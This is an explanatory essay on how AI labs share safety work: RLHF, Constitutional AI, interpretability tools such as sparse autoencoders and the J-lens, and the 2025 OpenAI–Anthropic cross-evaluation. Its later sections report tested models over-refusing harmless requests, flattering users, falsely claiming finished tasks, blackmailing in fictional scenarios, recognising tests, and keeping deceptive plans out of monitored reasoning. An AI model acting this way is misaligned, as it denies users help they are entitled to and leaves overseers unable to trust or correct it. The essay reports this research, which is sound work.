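- The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
- The model writes two answers to a request, and a model judges which fits a principle better. These judgments take the place of human ones when the researchers train the reward model for harmlessness. They still used human labels for helpfulness.

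The judging step can be simple. The prompt in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) shows a model a conversation and two replies, and asks which better fits a given principle "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". The model responds only with A or B.

With a method like this, a developer can add a rule by writing a sentence and generating new labels, instead of retraining contractors and paying for another round of comparisons. It also spares people from reading a lot of unpleasant text. The disadvantage is that the judge's blind spots cause errors in the labels, and people may never look at most of those labels.

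### The alignment tax

RLHF can make a model worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that the standard version of their training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Like the theorists of the AI race, they worried that this loss in performance, called an alignment tax, would give people a reason to use the unaligned model.

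They reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. The model then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but still did worse on translation and two reading tests. Raters liked the answers as much as before. Strengthening the penalty for drifting worked less well.

Bai, Jones and colleagues found that their small models did noticeably worse on standard tests after RLHF, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well or better. If that holds generally, labs with the largest models lose the least performance by using RLHF, which is fortunate because people worry most about those models.

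Labels and computing power cost money too, and the bill grew as the tasks got harder:

| Project | Human feedback | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | About 5 hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage | About $25 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Thousands of hours | 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 40 contractors; example answers for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000 | About 65 petaflop/s-days for the largest model |

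A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Training the original GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, and the two main InstructGPT training runs added less than 2% to that. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment was a better investment than a larger model, at least for their customers' tasks.

### Did sharing make precaution cheaper?

Meta used RLHF, which it had not developed, for the Llama 2 models it released in 2023. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues reported training their reward models partly on Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summary comparisons. This is unusually direct evidence of one lab using another's safety research. But Meta also collected more than a million comparisons of its own, so the free data can't have saved it much on labeling. Meta presumably benefited more from knowing that the method worked and which problems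 to expect.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization, which reduced the computation the method required for everyone, including the two labs that developed it. It starts from the same Bradley–Terry formula but trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024.

It's harder to say what would have happened without the joint paper. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and said their contribution was to make it work at a larger scale. Ziegler and colleagues noted that another group, Böhm and colleagues, had independently trained a summarizer on human judgments the same year. Other labs would probably have developed the method eventually, so sharing may have saved them a year or two and many failed experiments.

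Adoption also doesn't prove that labs will invest in safety once it costs less. InstructGPT was a better product than GPT-3, so even a company that cared nothing about accidents would have wanted the method. Critics argue that RLHF sped up the race between labs for this reason. The theoretical models discussed earlier concern precautions that put a careful lab at a disadvantage, and RLHF mostly didn't. Harmlessness training fits those models better, because refusing a request can annoy a paying customer. Published data and Constitutional AI did lower the cost of that precaution, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

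### What labs use in 2025 and 2026

Labs still train on preferences, but people now supply a smaller share of the feedback. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a reward that combines a model of human preferences with a second model that grades answers against written criteria. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists both human feedback and Constitutional AI. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution and said that Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible replies. Anyone, including competitors, may reuse the text.

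For mathematics and programming, labs increasingly skip human preferences and reward answers that pass an automatic check. The Chinese lab DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but kept reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Fatigue and flattery don't affect an automatic check, but it works only for tasks where somebody can write one, and researchers developed RLHF to train models on tasks where that isn't possible.

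### Why RLHF doesn't make a system safe

Comparisons train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will judge better, but not whether either is acceptable. If both explain how to make a poison, the person comparing them will choose the clearer one unless they mark the pair as impossible to compare or have instructions to put safety first. Adding 100 points to both answers' scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry prediction, so the formula has no score below which an answer counts as dangerous.

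The model's behavior therefore depends heavily on who judges and what they are told. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI wrote their instructions, and most of the prompts came from its customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected these people's preferences and did not claim that these were the right preferences to use.

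The contractors' instructions favored answers that admitted uncertainty. Probably as an unintended result, InstructGPT would say that nobody can accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Training also rarely included questions with false premises, and when asked why it's important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories.

People also like to hear that they are right, and eight years after the robot hand, OpenAI still released a model that had learned to please the people rating it. In April 2025 the company withdrew this update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had started flattering users and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

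A model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following harmful ones. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about the same amount without that request, and far more when asked to be toxic. Stiennon and colleagues warned that the technique could also train models to manipulate people. Whoever trains the model chooses which preferences it learns, so a rival lab that adopts the method can use it for any purpose.

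The most serious limit is that people can't judge some work. A contractor can check a summary of a Reddit post by reading the post, but might not spot a security hole in 10,000 lines of code. If the hole made the program look finished sooner, RLHF would reward it. RLHF also can't distinguish a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only when it expects someone to check, since both get the same ratings. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help people judge, which is one approach to scalable oversight, but developers would then need to be able to trust those systems.

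## Interpretability research published across labs

Interpretability researchers look for evidence inside a model, whereas RLHF relies only on judgments of what the model writes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published interpretability research, and since 2020 they have repeatedly used and tested one another's methods, sometimes casting doubt on them.

### Features and circuits in a vision network

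Much of this research descends from a project at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, suggested studying a neural network roughly as a biologist studies cells, one neuron and one connection at a time. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features: a network consists of meaningful features, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer, and sometimes to a single neuron.
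- Circuits: weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network that carry out algorithms people can understand.
- Universality: similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their main subject was InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers had built. One of its circuits recognizes cars. A neuron partway through the network takes input from a window detector and a wheel detector in the layer before, and it looks for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

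car = max(0, windows at top + wheels at bottom − 1.2)

If both detectors fire at strength 1, the car neuron fires at 0.8. If only one fires, the sum is below zero and the neuron doesn't fire. Researchers can test this account by setting the wheel weight to zero, which should stop the neuron from responding to cars. If it still responds, they have misunderstood the circuit.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of curve-detecting neurons by hand, and these neurons responded to curves much like the ones the network had learned. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the algorithm, since a badly mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

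Universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features, matters most for sharing between labs. If every network had its own features, a lab could learn little about its own model from a rival's discoveries about another. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several well-known vision networks but called their evidence for universality anecdotal.

### An open project with few outside authors

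Distill, an online journal, published the work as a "thread" of short articles and invited anyone to add to it or criticize it. The organizers thought a group could study all of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons. People could propose articles in an open chat channel. Previous authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled any disagreements.

By January 2021 the channel had more than 600 members, but the thread's index lists nine articles and no separate critical commentaries. At least six of the thread's nine named participants worked at OpenAI. The open invitation seems to have attracted many more readers and informal critics than authors.

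Some informal help came from competitors. Olah and colleagues credited Tom McGrath of DeepMind with pointing out that interpretability resembled a young science that hadn't yet agreed on its methods. Google and OpenAI researchers had also published together on vision networks in 2019, and Google Research described that work in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with images of what activates each neuron in eight vision networks (InfoQ, 2020). The announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, gives two practical reasons for the site. Generating these images for a whole network can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. The site also gives every neuron its own link, so researchers at different institutions can be sure they are discussing the same neuron in the same version of InceptionV1, which had five versions.

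The journal Distill stopped taking new work in July 2021. Its volunteer editors had burned out, after sometimes spending more than 50 hours improving a single article. They also no longer believed that a journal made institutions take unconventional research more seriously (Distill, 2021). But they had valued the journal as a neutral place for authors from several institutions to publish. They worried that an article on one organization's blog would look like that organization's property and discourage others from collaborating.

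### Anthropic continues the work on language models

After leaving OpenAI, Olah helped to found Anthropic. In December 2021 the company started the Transformer Circuits thread, a series of interpretability papers and notes, on its own site. The research remained free to read but no longer had a neutral host.

The thread's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, is about transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

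The framework divides an attention head's work into two parts that researchers can study separately. If *x*ᵢ is the residual stream at the current token and *x*ⱼ is the one at an earlier token, then:

attention paid to token *j* is proportional to exp(*x*ᵢᵀ *A* *x*ⱼ)

information copied from token *j* = *B* *x*ⱼ

The matrix *A* determines which words the head attends to, and *B* determines what it copies from them. Because these are separate, a one-layer model that uses a head to learn the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also becomes more likely to mistakenly write "keep in bay". What the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

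Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. Neel Nanda made the same comparison in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), though he called the definition of the field "an annoyingly fuzzy question". Nanda co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* at Anthropic and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

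### Induction heads, step by step

With two layers, attention heads can work together. The Anthropic researchers found a common combination that lets a model repeat a pattern from earlier in a text. Suppose a story mentions "Dr Okafor" and later says "Dr" again. Treating each word as one token, the model can predict the name in three steps:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of "Okafor" now contains the information "preceded by Dr".
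2. When the model reaches the second "Dr", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position containing "preceded by Dr" and finds "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies "Okafor" and makes it more likely as the next word.

The model doesn't need to have learned anything about Dr Okafor. The same steps work for a random sequence of words that wasn't in its training data.

In March 2022, Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt. The researchers measured this ability by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. Across 34 transformers, the ability improved abruptly early in training, at about the same time as induction heads formed. In small models, removing the heads removed much of the ability. For the largest models, the evidence was mostly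 correlational, so something else that developed at the same time could have been responsible.

Outsiders could check the basic mechanism with little compute because small transformers are easy to train. They soon found induction heads in public models such as GPT-2, and people designing alternatives to the transformer later used induction to test their designs. Induction heads are probably the best evidence for universality in language models, though they are only one rather simple circuit.

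### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but in the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it let the network represent more features than it had neurons. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because the same activity could mean a dog or a car.

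In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Anthropic studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three features as directions on a flat surface, 120 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Networks commonly set negative numbers to zero, which gives the right answer of 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together.

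A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. It takes a model's activity *x* and rewrites it as a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero. It then uses only those features to produce *x̂*, a reconstruction of the original:

*f* = max(0, *Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

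The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number and strength of active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose λ is 0.1. Forty features at strength 0.5 that reconstruct *x* perfectly give a loss of 2. Three features at strength 2 that leave a squared error of 1 give a loss of 1.6, so training favors the three. The loss doesn't require the features to make sense to people, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

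### Three labs work on the same tool

Anthropic reported in October 2023 that a sparse autoencoder had found separate features for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences in a one-layer transformer. Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the large labs, had published similar results on small public models a few weeks earlier.

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, and excessive praise, among others. When the researchers set the bridge feature to a high value, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's behavior and didn't merely activate when the topic came up.

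OpenAI published its own autoencoder research on GPT-4 in June. When the researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power, so even an autoencoder with 16 million features was missing a great deal. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, had moved to Anthropic by the time it came out.

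The sparsity penalty also makes autoencoders underestimate the strength of features, which the labs fixed in different ways. If a feature's true strength is 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives it a strength of 1.8, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction. DeepMind's gated autoencoders, published in April 2024, determine separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. OpenAI dropped the penalty and had its autoencoder keep only the *k* strongest features for each token. Another DeepMind design, published in July, keeps a feature only if its strength exceeds a learned threshold.

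Anthropic published its own tests of the gated and top-*k* designs on 28 June, about three weeks after OpenAI's paper, according to *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's automated feed of Anthropic's posts. Publication let all three labs compare their options within a few months, though each would probably have found some remedy alone.

DeepMind made the largest release in August 2024 with Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 family of open-weights models. The autoencoders cover every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. Training them took about 15% as much computing power as training the middle-sized model, which would be too expensive for most university groups.

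| Date | Lab | Model studied | Features | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | One-layer transformer | Up to 131,072 | A paper and a feature browser |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million | A paper and a browser for some features |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million | A paper, a feature browser, code, and autoencoders for GPT-2 |
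| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | More than 30 million in total | A paper and the autoencoders themselves |

The feature counts can't be used as a ranking because the Gemma Scope total combines hundreds of autoencoders, and many features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude never became active.

### DeepMind's poor results

In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, was nearly perfect, even on requests unlike the training examples. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse on those unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap, and the team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority.

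Companies have little commercial reason to publish a result like this, since a rival that reads it could avoid months of similar work. DeepMind had also just spent a lot on the method. Anthropic had tried the same kind of application five months earlier, when it published a preliminary comparison of feature-based and ordinary classifiers for harmful text.

Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite the test's results, because they can find features that nobody thought to search for, while training a probe requires knowing what to look for and labeling examples of it. Anthropic was still developing the method in mid-2026, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant. The company asks readers to treat the results in these updates like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and it is unlikely to turn some of them into papers. DeepMind didn't abandon autoencoders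 either, and later released a second Gemma Scope for its Gemma 3 models.

### Attribution graphs and shared tracing tools

A list of features shows what a model represents but not how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, the same week as DeepMind's report, Anthropic published attribution graphs, which are meant to show these steps for a single prompt. The researchers first train transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what part of a layer computes. They replace those parts of the model with the transcoders, run the prompt, and draw an arrow wherever one feature contributes directly to another. Then they remove the weaker arrows to make the graph readable.

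The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered Sacramento. This result is much better evidence than the graph alone, which might have described the transcoders rather than the model. Anthropic said its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

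Two months later, Anthropic released open-source software for making the graphs. Participants in its fellowship program built the software with the research group Decode. It worked on small models from Google and Meta, and for Google's model it used transcoders that DeepMind had released with Gemma Scope. Users could view the graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research.

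In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint review, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. They reported replications on open models, compared different kinds of transcoder, and discussed what the graphs leave out. One large gap was that the original graphs showed information moving between tokens but not why an attention head attended to one token rather than another. Anthropic had published a method for explaining this at the end of July, and by May 2026 Neuronpedia had announced circuit tracing with attention. Anthropic also published a note that August on how transcoders can give a false account of a model's mechanism, which competitors using transcoders needed to know.

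### The J-lens and its replications

In July 2026 Anthropic published a tool that is much easier for others to copy. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that a model's internal activity is inclined to make it say, now or later. It works in three steps:

1. At some layer, calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones.
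2. Average these effects over many tokens and about 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix *J* for that layer.
3. Multiply any activity *h* from that layer by *J*, and convert the answer into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary.

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the matrix that the model normally uses to choose its next token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

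Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that the lens picks out the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, but the model seems to depend on it for deliberate reasoning. In one experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named the franc as the country's old currency. But it kept writing in Spanish when it continued the passage.

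An Anthropic paper compared the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on drafts and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, objected that the draft hadn't shown that information enters the J-space all at once, as they think it does in the brain. They also thought the J-space's apparent capacity of about 25 concepts was high. Anthropic added experiments in which ambiguous evidence quickly resolved into one interpretation, and an analysis that reduced the 25 concepts to about six distinct ideas.

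Nanda, writing from a rival lab, had also received an advance draft, and he and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
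| Finding concepts across languages, and the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
| Facts that require two steps, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne | Seemed to work, but swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning a line of poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Failed |

Nanda still considered the core claims replicated, and attributed the failures to either mistakes by his team or a weaker model. He was less persuaded by some of Anthropic's safety experiments. When the researchers suppressed concepts like "fake", Claude sometimes behaved worse, which they took as a sign that it had previously recognized it was being tested. Nanda pointed out that the suppression might just have stopped Claude from writing those words, which alone could change its later behavior.

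Nanda's team also made a new finding, which he called preliminary. When Qwen read ambiguous sentences, such as the first line of what might be a poem, the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean". When the team suppressed these phrases, Qwen became worse at noticing puns and rhymes.

The replication took little computing power. The method needs about one backward pass (the calculation that finds the effect of each small change) for every prompt and every number in the residual stream. Qwen's residual stream has 5,120 numbers, so the 25 prompts the team used took about 128,000 passes, whereas 1,000 prompts would take about 5 million. Nanda reported that a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, did most of the replication fairly well from the paper alone.

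Others followed within months. Anthropic released its reference code under a license that lets anyone reuse it, including competitors. One collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *jspace lenses*, contains lenses made with that code for five open-weights models. Another, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, includes one for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. At least one attempt clearly failed, as the LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than Claude, so it may not have much of a workspace to find.

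### What outsiders still can't check

These replications show that the J-lens finds something in several models. They can't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. When the arithmetic experiment failed on Qwen, Nanda couldn't run it on Claude to learn whether the model or his code was responsible. Dehaene and Naccache could propose experiments, but only Anthropic could run them.

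Outsiders also lack the training data. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, so anyone could look up which training images activated a given neuron. Frontier labs don't publish the full data behind their language models, and even Gemma and Qwen come without it. Nanda's team substituted the Pile, a public collection of text, which is adequate for building a lens but not for finding where a model learned a feature.

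Openness has worked best for methods. Labs adopted each other's autoencoder designs, DeepMind published evidence against a tool it had helped improve, and outsiders built on software and autoencoders they couldn't have afforded to make. Outsiders still mostly have to trust a company's findings about its own commercial models.

Sharing has probably also made it cheaper to study a model's internals. Nanda thought the J-lens was worth replicating on Gemini, Google's commercial model, to help investigate suspicious behavior. If DeepMind does this, it will be using a rival's safety method on its own product for a small fraction of what the method cost to develop.

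### Little effect on release decisions so far

Anthropic used interpretability in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in September 2025. The researchers found internal signs that the model recognized some tests as tests, and when they suppressed those signs, it misbehaved more often in some cases. The finding may have made the company trust its other tests less, but there seems to be no public case of a lab delaying, changing or canceling a release because of an interpretability result.

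The tools may not be reliable enough for that yet. Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and he would use it mainly to suggest explanations that investigators then check in other ways. He sees sparse autoencoders as similarly useful and limited. A manager would want stronger evidence than a suspicious word in a list before postponing an expensive product.

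Interpretability might affect how labs train models before it affects whether they release them. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior also improved in conversations that nobody interrupted, and mostly got worse again when the researchers removed the related concepts from its J-space. Rival labs can try this on their own models, but they can't independently check how well it worked on Claude.

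## Shared evaluation tools and tests of rivals' models

Any paying customer can test how Claude behaves by sending it questions and reading the answers, but outsiders need Anthropic's help to study its internal activity. Labs can therefore check some of a rival's safety claims by testing the model the rival sells.

### Why a test is cheaper to share than a training method

A lab can adopt another lab's test without changing its own models, so the models don't get worse for customers. The lab needs only the questions, a way to run them and a rule for scoring the answers. A borrowed training method is harder to adopt because the lab has to train its own models with it.

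A lab usually loses little by sharing a test. A competitor can't learn how to build a stronger model from a test of whether a model flatters people. Tests of skill are riskier to share, because a competitor can use them as training targets.

When labs use the same test, their claims become comparable. Suppose one lab reports that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and another reports 94%. If the first lab wrote blunt requests and the second wrote disguised ones, the second model may well be safer. The test conditions, including the number of attempts, also have to match. A model that complies on 5% of attempts will comply at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

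Testing a model can make it easier to find out which precautions it needs, though running the test doesn't make the model any safer. The test also gives competitors some evidence about how careful a lab has been.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on the other's models. They exchanged results to catch misunderstandings, then published separate reports on 27 August. Anthropic published *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI published its report under nearly the same title (OpenAI, 2025).

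| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public API, with some external safety filters relaxed | Public API, with some external safety filters relaxed |
| Main subjects | Misuse, needless refusals, sycophancy, whistleblowing, blackmail, sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, wrong answers, scheming |

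An API lets a customer's software use a model directly, without the instructions and filters in a product like ChatGPT. The labs relaxed the filters, which would have blocked some of the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and a member of the public might have had more requests blocked.

All of these models were already on sale. GPT-5 wasn't available during testing, but OpenAI had released it by the time the reports came out.

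### What OpenAI found

OpenAI gave the models two tests of factual questions without letting them search the web. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused as many as 70% of the questions. On one of the tests, OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, and they gave more correct answers than the Claude models but also far more wrong ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 as for the two Claude models.

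Whether it is better for a model to refuse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer, but the first answers 100 questions and the second answers 30. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts half a point, the first model scores 25 and the second scores 7.5. If each wrong answer subtracts two points instead, the second model does better, with −15 against −50.

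Refusing more questions didn't always make a model's remaining answers more reliable. On music questions, Opus 4 refused 62% and got half of the rest right, while Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got a quarter of the rest right. Out of 100 music questions, Opus would give about 19 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and Sonnet about 5 right and 14 wrong.

Claude did well when users tried to override a developer's instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret, and the Claude models slightly outperformed o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the developer's rules. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini on a set of 60 forbidden questions, each asked in about 20 variations. But after reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

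The scheming tests ran each model 100 times in each of 13 scenarios. One scenario gives the model an impossible programming task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished. Overall, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while Opus 4 with reasoning turned on and o4-mini schemed more. An average over so few scenarios can mislead, because a model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the others averages 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in all 13. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never or almost never schemed.

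When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated the plan openly in its reasoning, but Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even as it misled people. Such avoidance makes it harder to catch deception by monitoring a model's reasoning, the subject of the joint paper by researchers from several labs.

### What Anthropic found

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It played the user in simulated conversations, and Claude then scored the tested model's behavior. The misuse scores combine about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 of 80 turns.

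GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most worrying on misuse. When a developer's instructions encouraged it, they often helped simulated users with clearly harmful projects, including terrorist attacks and illegal drugs, usually with little persuasion. Opus 4 sometimes did the same but resisted more. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Bowman and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about o4-mini. In their summary, they describe it as at least as well aligned as Claude overall, but they later group it with the GPT models as worse on misuse and many other measures.

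o3 refused harmless requests more often than any other model, in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The test scenarios were extreme, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer such refusals.

Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The worst cases involved simulated users who seemed to be delusional. The models usually pushed back at first and suggested getting help, but after a few turns they began to encourage the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Even o3, when instructed to emphasize empathy, helped a simulated cancer patient build a case against an oncologist she believed was poisoning her, and it never raised the possibility of paranoia as her story grew more implausible.

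Anthropic's charts show average scores, but it published no sycophancy percentages. The scores depend heavily on a "fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts", so only clear differences between models are informative.

In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the figures aren't comparable with those for Claude. Claude was better than OpenAI's models at secretly sabotaging a task, mostly because it was better at using Anthropic's tools in general.

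### The limits of the exercise

Both labs ran their tests with few changes, which made the comparison less fair. Anthropic had OpenAI's models use tools through a text-only system it had built for Claude, instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this system in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that required reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could quote at length from Opus 4's reasoning.

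OpenAI's tests were biased toward the weaknesses of its own models. Its staff had found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking OpenAI's models, then ran the same prompts on Claude. The scheming scenarios were mostly ones that had caught OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Claude may have other weaknesses that these tests didn't cover, so a good score is less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios have the same problem when used on OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's researchers designed them around Claude's known faults.

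The ranking also changed with the method. Anthropic ran a second auditor, based on Sonnet 4, that chose its own lines of attack in 50 investigations of each model. This time o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

It is hard to tell what the exercise changed. OpenAI said that Anthropic's criticisms largely matched problems it was already working on, and that GPT-5 had improved on several of them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. Neither company credited a specific improvement to its rival's tests. The clearer benefit was to the tests, since both labs found faults in their own tools by using them on unfamiliar models.

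### No confirmed second round

Relations between the companies were already strained when the reports appeared. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless discussed testing each other's models again. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported talks about a formal agreement. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding deal earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep any of the other's data.

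News outlets disagreed about whether the negotiations continued. In *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, Rai (2026) described them as ongoing. Two days later, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's account is third-hand, since it relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting, but the word "neared" in The Information's headline also suggests that the deal didn't close. There is no public sign that the two labs have repeated the exercise or that another lab has joined it.

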